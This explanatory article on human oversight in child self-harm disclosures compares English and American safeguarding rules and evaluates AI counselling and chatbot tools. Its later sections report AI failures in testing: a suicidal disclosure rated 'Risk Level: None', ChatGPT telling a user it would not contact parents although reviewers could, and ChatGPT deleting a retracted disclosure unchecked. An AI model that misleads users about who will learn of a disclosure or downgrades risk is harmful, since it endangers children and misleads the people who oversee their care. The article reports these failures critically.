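# Human-in-the-Loop Decisions in Safeguarding and Crisis Cases: What AI May Do and Who Answers for the Outcome

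## What has to be decided when a child discloses self-harm and asks for secrecy?

Safeguarding means protecting children from harm, including self-harm, and institutions and their staff have a duty to do it. Schools do much of this work because teachers and counsellors see children most days and may be the first people a child in trouble tells. A disclosure is what the child tells an adult or types into software. An adult breaks confidence by passing it on to a parent, a colleague or an outside agency without the child's agreement. Before that happens, somebody has to decide whom to tell, how soon and how, usually with little information and a distressed child in the room.

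Schools and services can now use software for parts of this work, such as finding the relevant rule, summarising a child's file, flagging a message, scoring a risk or drafting a letter home. The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, meaning that the software's output takes effect only after a person has reviewed it or made the decision. The term covers both a counsellor who thinks hard about a draft and one who approves it unread. The safeguard's value depends on what the person has to decide, which is easiest to see in a case that involves no software.

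### One case, seven decisions

A 14-year-old tells a school counsellor about repeated self-harm. The child denies any plan to die and asks the counsellor not to tell their parents. The school's file contains a two-year-old note recording an unconfirmed concern about violence at home, and the counsellor does not know what has happened in the family since.

The request sounds like a single yes-or-no question. The counsellor in fact faces seven:

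1. How urgent is the danger? Does the child need medical care or protection now, or is there time to think?
2. Can the child consent to confidential help, that is, agree to counselling or treatment without a parent's involvement?
3. Should the counsellor break confidence at all?
4. If so, whom should they tell: a colleague, one parent, both, a doctor, social workers?
5. In what order?
6. What should the counsellor say to the child first, and how much say should the child have in what follows?
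7. What should go on record, and where?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A child may be mature enough to accept counselling without a parent's permission and still be in enough danger that the counsellor has to tell someone. The order of steps matters as much as the choice of whom to tell, because if someone calls a violent household before anyone has asked about the violence, the call cannot be undone.

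### Why confidentiality has limits

*The School Counselor and Confidentiality* (1974, revised 2024), from the American School Counselor Association (ASCA), bases the duty of confidentiality on the student's right to privacy and the trust that counselling needs. Confidentiality also has a practical purpose, because a child who expects the news to reach home may say less, or nothing. ASCA warns in its code of ethics, the *ASCA Ethical Standards for School Counselors* (1984, revised 2022), that students may play down their risk to escape further scrutiny or a call to their parents. The 14-year-old has denied any plan to die and asked for secrecy in the same conversation. The denial may well be true, but a child who dreads a call home has a motive to deny a plan whether or not there is one. A counsellor with a reputation for passing everything on will hear less of what they need to judge the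 urgency.

An unlimited promise of secrecy fails for a different reason: the counsellor makes it before knowing what it covers. In *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Part one* (2026), the Department for Education tells staff in English schools never to promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse to themselves, because silence may not be in the child's interests. Self-harm on its own is not abuse, but the department warns that it can be a sign that a child has suffered abuse, neglect or exploitation. A counsellor who promises secrecy about self-harm may then learn that the promise also covers abuse. The practice advice in *Self Harm and Suicidal Behaviour* warns about promises of confidentiality to young people who self-harm, and against making them promise to stop.

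ASCA advises counsellors to explain the limits of confidentiality early and often, in handbooks, in classroom lessons and face to face, in words that suit the child's age. Children who know the limits can choose what to say, and some will say nothing because the counsellor can't promise full secrecy.

Telling a parent is often the safe course. Parents can keep watch at night and at weekends, take the child to a doctor, and provide history that the school lacks. In *Self-harm* (2022), guideline NG225, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on health and care in England, advises staff to be aware of these benefits. It adds that relatives can still provide information about a person who has not agreed to involve them.

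If the old note was right, though, the parent who answers the phone may be the violent adult the child fears, and would learn from the call that the child has been talking to the school. A parent who is not violent may still panic or punish the child, who may then conclude that speaking up was a mistake. The guideline committee discussed a similar problem, according to an evidence review published by NICE. Members worried about staff asking a patient about abuse in front of a companion who might be the abuser. They also agreed that a patient might have brought the companion for support, and might need that person there to find the courage to speak about abuse.

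Research gives almost no guidance on how often telling a parent helps or hurts. For the same review, NICE searched in February 2021 for studies published since 2000 that compared ways of handling consent, confidentiality or safeguarding after self-harm. It would have accepted randomised trials, or cohort studies with at least 50 people in each group, and was looking for effects on repeated self-harm, suicide, patients' satisfaction and breaches of confidentiality. It found no eligible study. Interviews or surveys of young people may exist, but they would not have met the criteria. The committee therefore wrote its recommendations by informal consensus, drawing on members' experience and existing guidance.

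### The English standard

In English law, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment without a parent if the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the treatment involves. This is called *Gillick competence*, after a 1985 House of Lords ruling on whether doctors could give contraceptive advice to under-16s without their parents' knowledge. Children do not gain it at a set age, and it is assessed for each decision, so the same 14-year-old might be competent to agree to weekly counselling but not to weigh up a course of medication. To judge it, a counsellor would ask the child to explain, in their own words, what the help involves, what could happen without it, and what they would lose by not involving their parents.

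The NICE committee thought it important that professionals understand Gillick competence, because a wrong assessment can either exclude a capable child from decisions or leave an incapable one to make them. The guideline originally included a line that health and social care staff should be able to assess it. NICE removed that line in August 2024, when it cut recommendations that its other guidelines already covered. It described the change as presentational, with no change to practice intended.

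A counsellor may go on helping a Gillick-competent child without a parent's consent, but does not have to stay silent when the child is in danger. A child who is not Gillick competent still has a claim to privacy and to be heard.

The NICE guideline NG225 is brief on confidentiality. It recommends that staff ask as early as possible for the person's consent to share information, and that they have specialist advice available at all times and legal advice when they need it. All staff should ask about violence at home as early as possible and, where appropriate, when the person is alone. Teachers and other non-health staff should take the person's views into account when making decisions. The recommendations on confidentiality set no threshold at which a professional must break it, and the guideline is not mandatory.

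A school's procedure comes from Department for Education guidance, which schools and colleges in England must have regard to. In the guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice that staff follow unless they have good reason not to. The 2026 edition came into force on 1 September 2026, and all staff must read Part one in full, according to the government's page for *Keeping children safe in education* (2015, updated 2026). Wilson and Murphy (2026) write in *KCSiE 2026*, a briefing from the law firm Browne Jacobson, that this is the first edition to name self-harm in that part. They say the 2025 edition's only instruction for a mental health concern was to speak to the designated safeguarding lead.

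The designated safeguarding lead (DSL) remains the centre of the procedure. In *Keeping children safe in education 2026* (2026), the full guidance, the department describes the DSL as a senior member of the school's leadership team who takes lead responsibility for safeguarding and child protection. Trained deputies may carry out the tasks, but the lead responsibility should stay with the DSL. The DSL or a deputy should be available to staff throughout school hours in term time. The reasoning behind the role is that no single practitioner has a full picture of a child's life, and the DSL is likely to have the fullest one in the school. In the running example the DSL may know why a colleague wrote the note and what happened afterwards. (NG225 has a "designated lead" as well, but in NICE's *Terms used in this guideline* that title belongs to the person who leads on students' mental health and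 wellbeing, who need not be the DSL.)

A counsellor on an English school's staff therefore has part of the third decision made for them. Staff who are concerned about a child's welfare should immediately speak to the DSL or, if the DSL is unavailable, to a senior leader or the local authority's children's social care department. The DSL's broad options are then to have the school support the child itself, start a Family Help assessment (a route to early support for a family), or refer the child to statutory services. The referral should be immediate if the child is suffering harm or is likely to.

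Under the first option, the DSL considers whether to inform the parents to support the child's wellbeing, where doing so does not place the child at additional risk. The passage creates neither a duty to inform them nor a right to secrecy. The department expanded it after a public consultation in spring 2026. In the *Keeping children safe in education 2026 Government consultation response* (2026), the department explains that it wanted to make clearer the importance of engaging parents when children are distressed, and to balance this with safeguarding.

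The child's refusal does not prevent any of these steps. Data protection law permits staff to share sensitive information without consent if they have good reason and sharing it will help to safeguard the child in time. They should still share only what is relevant and necessary. A form tutor, for example, may need to know only that a pupil is having a hard month.

### The American standard

The United States has no national counterpart to this guidance. A counsellor's obligations there depend on state law, district policy and court rulings on counsellors' duties. ASCA's code sets the professional norm, and its 2022 revision was still current in mid-2026.

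Under the code, a counsellor keeps a student's confidence unless the law requires otherwise or a breach is necessary "to prevent serious and foreseeable harm to the student or others". ASCA does not set a single definition of such harm. It says the harm differs for each minor, depending on the student's age and development, the setting, the parents' rights and the nature of the harm, and that a counsellor in doubt should consult. ASCA also asks counsellors to balance their primary obligation to the student against parents' right to be the guiding voice in their children's lives.

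Once a student poses a serious and foreseeable risk to themselves, ASCA gives the counsellor little discretion over whether to tell the parents. The counsellor deliberates, consults colleagues such as the school nurse, psychologist or social worker, and then informs the parents, even if the danger seems relatively remote, because ASCA considers the consequences of denying parents a chance to intervene too serious. "Foreseeable" and "relatively remote" are hard to reconcile, and careful counsellors could defend either of two readings. On the first, the counsellor decides whether the harm is serious and foreseeable, and must tell the parents despite a low probability only if it is. On the second, stricter reading, counsellors must tell parents about nearly all self-harm.

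Two more rules apply because of the note in the file. ASCA expects counsellors to work out what information to share with parents and when sharing it would make a student unsafe. It also requires them to report abuse to the authorities when they reasonably suspect it, without waiting for certainty. Whether a two-year-old note amounts to reasonable suspicion today depends on what the child says next.

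Despite their different vocabulary, England and the United States both rule out a promise of unlimited secrecy, and a child should have a say in what happens in both. They differ over who is told first. In England, it is a colleague, the DSL, and the decision to contact the parents comes later and is conditional. In the United States, the counsellor can consult a colleague but is expected to tell a parent once the threshold is met. The English arrangement gives the 14-year-old less privacy at school and possibly more at home.

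### The case in an ethical decision-making model

ASCA tells counsellors to apply an ethical decision-making model before they break confidence, to work out the possible courses of action and their consequences. Such a model is an ordered list of questions, not a computer model. It is meant to stop a worried adult from acting on the first strong feeling and to leave reasons that a colleague can inspect.

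STEPS (Solutions to Ethical Problems in Schools), which Carolyn Stone published in 2001, is a well-known model for making ethical decisions in American school counselling. Its nine steps are to define the problem emotionally and intellectually; apply the ethical code and the law; consider the student's age and development; consider the setting, parents' rights and minors' rights; apply the principles of beneficence, autonomy, nonmaleficence, loyalty and justice; identify possible actions and their consequences; evaluate the chosen action; consult; and act.

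Staff assess urgency before all nine. If the child has a fresh injury, someone treats it. English staff who think a child is in danger should call 999 or have a parent or other suitable person take the child to an emergency department. If the need is urgent but not an emergency, they can ring 111 and choose the mental health option. NICE tells staff not to use risk scales to predict further self-harm, so they judge urgency from the conversation. If the 14-year-old needs no medical care today and nothing contradicts the denial of suicidal intent, there is time to use the model, but only hours.

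Defining the problem emotionally means the counsellor admits their feelings, perhaps loyalty to a child who trusted them and fear of blame if things go wrong. Defining it intellectually means recognising two concerns. The self-harm is a reason to involve the parents, but the possible violence is a reason not to involve them yet. The counsellor then applies the code and the law. In England, that means going to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL) the same day. In the United States, it means deciding whether the harm is serious and foreseeable.

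At 14 the child can probably follow an explanation of what counselling is and what happens to information, though distress may limit how much they take in. When considering the setting and the rights of parents, it is easy to miss that the parents may live in separate homes and that the note may concern only one of them.

The five principles then conflict. Beneficence, doing good, favours getting the child treatment and supervision. Nonmaleficence, avoiding harm, counts against a phone call that might set off violence. Autonomy and loyalty favour the child's request. Justice requires considering whether the counsellor would act the same way for a child from a family they knew and liked.

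Four courses of action are open:

| Course | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| The counsellor keeps the matter to themselves and goes on seeing the child | Preserves trust | Contrary to the English procedure; defensible in the United States only if the harm falls below the threshold |
| Tell the DSL, or consult a colleague, and keep working with the child towards telling a parent | Adds a second judgement and keeps the child involved | Leaves the parents unaware for a time |
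| Tell the DSL and inform a parent the same day | Supervision at home, faster treatment | Dangerous if the violence is real and continuing |
| Refer to children's social care before any contact with the parents | Someone can look into the home first | A heavy step if the old worry was unfounded; the child may feel betrayed |

The choice among the last three depends largely on what home is like now, which the counsellor does not yet know. The best next step is therefore to ask the child in private. If the child describes current violence, the case goes to children's social care, where a social worker should decide on the type of response within one working day. In the United States, it goes to child protective services.

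The next steps are evaluation, consultation and action, and action begins with the child. ASCA wants the counsellor to tell the student before passing anything on, if possible, and to let the student help decide how and when to do it, as far as their development allows. The 14-year-old might choose which parent hears first, or tell that parent in person with the counsellor in the room. The NICE committee reached a similar view, but recognised that staff may be unable to give advance warning when there is immediate concern for the person's safety and they expect the person to break off contact if told. Even then, the committee wanted staff to keep making decisions with the person afterwards.

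### Where two competent professionals could part ways

Suppose the child, asked alone, says that things at home are "fine now". One DSL explains to the child what will happen and rings the mother that afternoon, because the self-harm is repeated, the school cannot watch over the child at night, nothing has been added to the note in two years, and treatment will start sooner with a parent's help. Another DSL, with the same file, holds off calling, asks children's social care for advice and sees the child again first thing in the morning. This DSL gives "fine now" little weight, because a child who was afraid of someone at home would say the same thing and also ask for secrecy. The call cannot be undone, and with no sign of suicidal intent, a night's delay seems the smaller risk.

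Both DSLs have followed the guidance, but they disagree about what a child's reassurance is evidence of and which mistake would be worse. Further facts could lead them to agree. If the child mentioned suicide, the second DSL would stop waiting, and if a teacher reported that the child had lately been afraid to go home, the first DSL would not make the phone call. Without such facts, neither has grounds to call the other negligent. Two American counsellors could disagree in the same way at an earlier step, over whether repeated self-harm without suicidal intent is already "serious and foreseeable harm" or a matter to review with the student within days.

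English and American advice also differs on how to record the decision. English staff should write down every concern, discussion and decision, with the reasons, and good practice is to keep these records in a separate child protection file for each child, open only to those who need it. The entry should separate what someone observed from professional opinion and from history, so that the old worry about violence is not treated as fact after being repeated. ASCA advises counsellors to pass on highly sensitive information by phone or in person, and to keep it out of email and the educational record. American parents have a legal right to read that record, so a careless entry can reveal what the child said in confidence without anyone having decided to tell the parents. The English DSL should also record any decision not to make a referral, and the reasons for it, so a decision to wait until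 morning should be documented as fully as a decision to ring the mother.

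## How is the work divided between software and staff?

Software could have been used at almost any point in the 14-year-old's case, from finding the two-year-old note to contacting the mother. How much it influences the outcome depends on the job it does. Most of what it offers falls into seven jobs, listed here roughly from least to most influential: retrieve, summarise, alert, score, draft, recommend and act.

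*Retrieval* is software finding and presenting existing material, such as a law, a professional code or an entry in a case file. If a counsellor asks for anything on file about a child's home, the software shows a colleague's note as written. A summary has more influence, because the software selects what to include. If it shortens the note to "historic family issue" or omits it, a counsellor who reads only the summary has no reason to hesitate before phoning the child's home.

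An *alert* is a message telling a person that a child may be at risk. Alerts affect which conversations a counsellor reads, since a counsellor who relies on them is unlikely to open a conversation that produced none. A *risk score* is a number or category that estimates how likely a specified harm is. It also places the 14-year-old ahead of or behind the other children waiting for the same counsellor.

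Drafts and recommendations are both *suggestions*, in which software proposes a judgement, an action or wording that a person may accept, change or reject. A draft letter to the parents presupposes that someone will write to them, though it looks like clerical help. A recommendation ("inform the mother today") states the proposal openly, which makes it easier to dispute. A professional's departure from a recommendation is an *override*. In the most automated case, the software itself acts, sending the message to the mother without anyone reviewing it first.

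The ranking is only approximate. A search that misses the note could harm the child more than a bad recommendation that the counsellor reads and rejects. Alerts are also hard to rank. When a child confides in software by typing a disclosure and the software alerts the school, the alert has already broken that confidence, and staff can decide only who else should know.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have a finer scale, which Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The paper's main examples come from air traffic control.

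The scale has ten levels for decisions and actions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, informs them only on request at level 8 and only when its own rules call for it at level 9, and ignores them altogether at level 10.

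A human is in the loop only at level 5 or below. Suppose software drafts a message to the 14-year-old's mother at noon. At level 5, the software sends it only after the counsellor approves it, however long that takes. At level 6, the software sends it at one o'clock unless the counsellor stops it, and the counsellor may be with another child at that time.

The seven jobs fall under different functions. Retrieval acquires information, while summaries, alerts and scores analyse it. Drafts and recommendations are part of selecting a decision. One product can sit high on the scale for one function and low for another. For example, it might scan every message a pupil types without human involvement but leave each phone call to a person. A school therefore cannot tell from the phrase "human in the loop" in a vendor's brochure which function the human controls.

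The scale is an imperfect fit for safeguarding because it includes only two parties, an operator and a computer. The child also has a claim to be heard about what happens to the disclosure, and a system could give the counsellor full control without giving the child any say.

### The seven decisions in the example

Each of the seven decisions in the 14-year-old's case needs its own division of work between software and staff. The division below is a judgement, and a service with different staffing might divide some of the work differently.

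| Decision | Who decides | What software can contribute | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the danger? | Both: software may raise the alarm, a professional judges | An alert about a typed message, at any hour | Speed matters, but a denial of suicidal intent calls for follow-up questions and a look at the child |
| Can the child consent to confidential help? | Professional | The legal test and guidance on it | The answer depends on how this child explains this decision |
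| Should anyone break confidence? | Professional | The rule and the school's procedure | The most important fact, what home is like now, is not in the file |
| Whom to tell? | Both: software searches, a professional chooses | The old note and the list of contacts | A contact list shows who the parents are, but not which of them is safe to tell |
| In what order? | Professional | A checklist of required steps | Nobody can undo a call home |
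| What to tell the child, and how much say to give them? | Professional | Plain wording to adapt beforehand | The child needs to be able to question the person who is deciding |
| What goes on record? | Both: software drafts, a professional corrects and signs | A first draft from the counsellor's notes | Drafting saves time, but only someone who was there can separate observation from inference |

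Software makes no decision alone. It can do smaller supporting tasks without staff, such as immediately showing a crisis line's number or delivering the counsellor's message to the designated safeguarding lead (DSL). But it cannot bear *accountability*, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences.

The practical objection to this cautious division is that there may be no professional available to do their share. EdSurge reports that Brittani Phillips, a counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, supports around 360 middle school pupils. Children also make disclosures outside school hours. Services have responded to such shortages by giving software more of the work, though not always the same tasks.

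### Three ways to put AI into counselling

*AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues, 2026) sorts these services by the AI's position relative to the counsellor and the client. The paper is conceptual and tests no product. Its classification is useful here because it covers whom the child is talking to, which the automation scale leaves out.

In the first approach, an autonomous bot takes the counsellor's place. Some bots conduct whole courses of support. Others are a first point of contact and screen for distress, offer brief self-help and pass the person to a qualified human when the problem exceeds their limits. Steigerwald and colleagues regard autonomous bots as the riskiest approach because no human comes between the machine and the client. Existing liability rules assume that a human exercised judgement, so they want providers to specify in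 advance what triggers a transfer to a person and what happens if the transfer fails.

In a training simulator, the AI plays the client and a trainee counsellor practises on it. The trainee could rehearse telling a frightened 14-year-old that their self-harm cannot stay secret, and make mistakes without harming a child. Accountability here concerns the quality of the teaching. One simulator, VirCo, scored 83% for clinical plausibility in supervisors' ratings. According to the VirCo paper, validation studies often stop at rating the simulator and don't test whether trainees later do better with real clients.

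With counsellor-facing tools, the counsellor and client talk to each other while the AI summarises long exchanges, raises risk alerts and drafts replies on the counsellor's screen. In a randomised trial with 300 peer supporters on TalkLife, a tool called HAILEY suggested small changes to their messages and raised the empathy of the conversations by 19.6%. This result does not show that such tools improve decisions about whom to tell about a concern. The counsellor keeps ultimate responsibility, but the AI may influence their judgement in ways that nobody can trace afterwards, and the client may not know that it is being used. One proposed safeguard is to have clear procedures for documenting, reviewing and overriding the AI's suggestions.

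All three approaches assume a typed conversation, in which the AI can read everything the counsellor can. But the 14-year-old spoke in person, so the counsellor could also see their face and hear their tone of voice.

### Sonar: a coach answers for every message

Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) examines two services offered through schools, Sonar and Alongside, which divide the work differently. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, ran the assessment through its Youth AI Safety Institute with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Between January and April 2026, researchers posing as young users had over 3,100 exchanges, covering 13 conditions, with these two services and three consumer apps that anyone could download. The psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts.

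Sonar's users text a human "Wellbeing Coach", never a bot. The AI gives the coach context from earlier conversations, suggests replies, flags concerns and helps route cases to clinicians. The coach is responsible for every message sent. In Steigerwald and colleagues' terms, this is a counsellor-facing tool, and it stays at or below level 5 for the wording of replies.

Sonar's coaches, who text with pupils, hold at least a bachelor's degree in psychology, social work or a similar field, and complete 40 to 60 hours of training before they support young people. They are not licensed clinicians, but a licensed team monitors conversations in real time and can step in. Common Sense Media's press release *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) credits the safer model to apps that "integrate licensed human professionals", a description that fits Sonar's supervisors better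 than its coaches.

When a pupil discloses something that suggests a crisis, the coach keeps the conversation going while Sonar notifies school staff and tries to reach the emergency contact, usually the parent or guardian in the school's records. If Sonar cannot reach that person, it notifies the local authorities. The researchers simulated two such crises, one involving disordered eating and the other psychosis. Both times, a Sonar staff member phoned the emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, while the conversation was still going on. The coach told the researcher, who was posing as a pupil, that the call was taking place.

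For the 14-year-old, it matters most that an adult decides whether to phone home. Common Sense Media points out that this adult can judge when contacting a parent would be wrong, or when the law requires a report of suspected abuse. It is less certain that the adult would know enough to judge well. The AI's context comes from the child's earlier use of the service, and the assessment doesn't mention access to a school's child protection records. A coach would probably learn of the old note only by asking the school before phoning home, and in the tests Sonar contacted both within the same 15 minutes.

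Common Sense Media's main worry about the design is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept software's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough independent checking. Coaches at busy times handle about 15 conversations an hour on average, and sometimes 30 or more, which makes it tempting to use a ready-made reply. The assessment credits Sonar with well-documented escalation protocols in one place but urges the company to document and publish them in another.

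No peer-reviewed study has evaluated Sonar. The company reports that referrals to clinicians fell by 33% at partner schools, which could mean that pupils needed less specialist help or that fewer of them received it.

### Alongside: a chatbot talks and the school responds

Alongside lets pupils aged roughly 9 to 18 message an AI chatbot, presented as a cartoon llama called Kiwi, that teaches coping skills for everyday troubles. About 200 schools in 19 American states use it. Clinicians write the chatbot's prompts and review flagged chats, but nobody checks each reply before the pupil sees it. The chatbot refers serious cases onwards.

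Conversations are confidential unless the pupil expresses a risk of harm. When the software detects such a risk, the chatbot asks the pupil a set of structured questions. It then explains that the school counsellor will see the answers but not the earlier chat, and asks whether the pupil wants to add a message. The counsellor receives a text with a link to the details, and can also see alerts and their risk levels on a dashboard. The chatbot remains available after the handover. It closes any chat in which a pupil sends more than 60 messages in three hours, and shows the numbers for the 988 crisis lifeline and the emergency services.

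This is close to what a counsellor should do under the professional codes, since the child learns what will happen and has some say in it. But the youngest users may not understand the explanation. The researchers used accounts with user ages of 8, 11 and 15, and all three received replies at the reading level of a 12- or 13-year-old.

Withholding the earlier chat protects the pupil's privacy but gives the counsellor less information to judge by. If the 14-year-old had typed that they were afraid to go home, and the structured questions did not bring this out again, the counsellor would have to decide whether to ring the parents without knowing about that fear.

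In the simulated crises on all three accounts, Alongside notified school staff, and a real person followed up with the guardian and the school. In the most serious crisis, that person also began the legally required report of suspected abuse. Common Sense Media gives the same 15-minute figure as for Sonar but is less clear about who contacts the family first. Most of its assessment describes alerts to counsellors and administrators, but in one passage Alongside alerts "guardians and school staff" after a severe disclosure. Staff can check the old note before anybody rings home only if they receive the alert before the guardian does. A school should settle who is alerted first before it signs a contract.

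The software also gave the wrong risk rating to at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts, which appeared on the staff dashboard marked "Risk Level: None". A counsellor who opened the entry would have seen the disclosure, but one with a long list and little time would sensibly have started with the entries marked severe. This finding establishes that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Common Sense Media recommends that every alert about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders carry a rating that nobody can lower without human review.

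Elsa Friis, Alongside's director of product and clinical care, said the company had already implemented the recommendations in Common Sense Media's assessment (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*). Her example was a better response to signs of eating disorders, which the software had not consistently passed on to schools. Common Sense Media had not confirmed this change through testing when it published the assessment.

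Phillips, whose school in Florida uses Alongside, described a real alert to EdSurge. It reached her phone at about 7 p.m. and concerned an eighth grader whom the software had rated "severe". She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to work out how vulnerable he was, and also called the police. She tells pupils in advance that the chats are confidential until they can't be. The boy is now in ninth grade and greets her in the corridor, and she believes the episode built trust with the family. This is one case, told by a counsellor who likes the product, but in it the software sent the alert and she made every later decision, working from home in the evening.

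By February of the following school year she had counted 19 severe alerts from 393 active users. Some pupils triggered more than one, and a few were testing whether anybody was reading.

### What the 15 minutes measure

Common Sense Media says every product in this field should get a human being on the phone quickly. The evidence that Sonar and Alongside do this is limited. The 3,100 exchanges cover all five apps, and the researchers used only one account for Sonar and three for Alongside. Neither of the two Sonar crises with a reported phone call involved self-harm. School services are not open to the public, so somebody must have arranged the researchers' access, and the assessment does not specify whether the staff who responded knew the pupils were invented. The guardians were also simulated, so the test could not show what happens in a real home after a call. The researchers did not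 try to measure long-term effects on young people.

The old note also makes a fast call to a guardian a questionable standard for the 14-year-old's case. A better measure would be the time until a competent adult takes charge, and both services would probably do well on it in the simulated cases.

The contrast with the consumer apps is the assessment's central finding, and Common Sense Media attributes it to how the companies use people, not to better technology. When a tester expressed suicidal intent to Wysa, a consumer app, it offered responses that included "You misunderstood", and choosing that one ended the questions. The 14-year-old might well choose it, but with Sonar a person would have to decide whether to believe the denial. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, objected to Prothero that the researchers had tested the company's free app for adults and not the separate product it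 supplies to schools. Common Sense Media acknowledges the separate product but stresses that the free app is open to users from the age of 13. The objection weakens the comparison as evidence about human oversight in general, because the school services differ from Wysa's free app in their customers and purpose as well as their staffing.

The institute gets part of its funding from industry, including companies whose products it assesses. It says companies have no say in what it tests or publishes. The OpenAI Foundation is one of the funders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), and the institute has since given OpenAI's product for teenagers its worst rating.

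### When the chatbot company decides whom to tell

A child who types a disclosure into software may well be using a general chatbot that no school chose. In a 2026 survey by the institute, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot. In OpenAI's own procedure for telling parents, the human in the loop is an employee or contractor whom the child will never meet.

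The procedure works only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. Under an earlier version of the policy, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, software detects messages that suggest serious self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, and the parent then receives a notification. The current policy, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, keeps the human review for self-harm and adds concerns about disordered eating. Parents receive a brief description of the type of concern by email, text or push notification, without a transcript. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI informs the parent if the teenager does so. The company warns that the notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

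The reviewer has less information and fewer options than a designated safeguarding lead (DSL). A DSL can question the child, read the old note, consult children's social care or wait until morning. The policy describes a choice of whether to notify the one linked parent, and mentions no check on whether that parent is safe to tell. OpenAI's information sheet *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) refers to sharing information with "parents or emergency responders", but the current help page leaves it to parents to call the emergency services. Adults can use a separate feature, Trusted Contact, to choose in advance one person whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide.

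In August 2026 OpenAI launched a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Researchers tested them for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). They opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and held conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None produced a notification, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or afterwards.

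Four notifications arrived during the institute's wider testing, which ran for weeks. Two came before the August launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute reports no repeat notification after any of the four. The two later messages did not say when the conversation took place, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

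OpenAI disputes the result. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications work, and a spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before then. The institute replied that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark and others had not, but did not publish how many. The linking delay does not readily explain the notification that took three days. Repeating the test on accounts linked a day before testing would largely settle the dispute. The institute infers that notifications depend on a build-up of sensitive conversations rather than the seriousness of a single disclosure. This may be true, but the accounts that produced notifications were also older and on paid plans, while those that produced none were new and free.

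Notifying a parent can endanger a child, so it is too simple to treat every missing notification as a failure, as both sides do. Amara, one of the institute's invented teenagers, is 14 and lives with an abusive father whom she fears. Her mother is dead, so he was the only parent to notify, and the testers warned in one message that contacting "my dad" would put the writer's life in danger. A DSL who knew this would not have rung him. Amara needed help urgently, but a system that can reach only a linked parent had no safe way of getting it to her.

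The child may also be misinformed about who will find out. In one test, on an account with parental notifications switched on, ChatGPT said it would not contact the user's parents. That may be true of the chatbot itself, but OpenAI's reviewers could still have notified them. In another test, a user who had described symptoms of psychosis claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it and tell no one. ChatGPT advised talking to an adult, but it also removed the disclosures from its saved memory without any professional checking whether the child's retraction was true.

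OpenAI does not appear to have published the figures needed to judge how well its reviewers do their part: how many conversations its systems flag, how many notifications it sends, and how many it should have sent but did not. When the teenage version launched, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed the number of linked accounts and the speed of notifications among the unknowns. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asked how many people review flagged chats and how long they spend on each. That is a fair question because more than a million users of all ages talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week, according to OpenAI data from October 2025 reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. Only some of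 them are teenagers with linked accounts, but OpenAI has said the team that decides whether to tell their parents is small.

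## How far can a professional rely on what AI retrieves or records?

A professional can safely rely on retrieval only if the right text appears, even though showing what somebody else has written looks like the safest job to give to software. A counsellor who asks about the 14-year-old's case will act on the rules and file entries on the screen, and cannot tell from them what is missing. Records raise the same problem later, because colleagues who never met the child may rely on a case note for years.

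### From a question to a cited answer

The counsellor might type "Must I tell the parents?" into a tool that the school has connected to its policies, national guidance and pupil records. Most such tools use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them.

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, and converts each chunk into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and selects the chunks whose numbers are closest. Older keyword search looks for shared words, and can miss a passage about "carers" when the counsellor typed "parents". Many systems then run a second model, a reranker, which compares the question with each selected chunk and keeps the few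 that match best. The language model receives the question and the remaining chunks, writes a summary and attaches citations.

The counsellor sees only the summary and its citations, not what each stage discarded. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) measured these losses on 532 realistic questions about Canadian case law, which law students and a paralegal had also answered. With the best overall setup, the first ten results contained on average 46% of the documents that the human experts had relied on. A few of the relevant cases can be enough for a sound answer, so missing documents do not always make the answer wrong. Separately, 8% to 29% of the claims in the written answers, depending on the system, had no support in the retrieved documents. A citation therefore shows that a document was among the model's inputs, but the reader still has to check whether it supports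 the sentence.

A language model wrote one of the test questions in the voice of a member of the public whose former partner kept entering the house even after the police had been involved. Two of the systems returned a case in which police officers entered a murder suspect's trailer without permission. The texts are similar in topic because both involve police and an unwanted entry into a home, but the legal issue is different, and in the case it was the police who entered.

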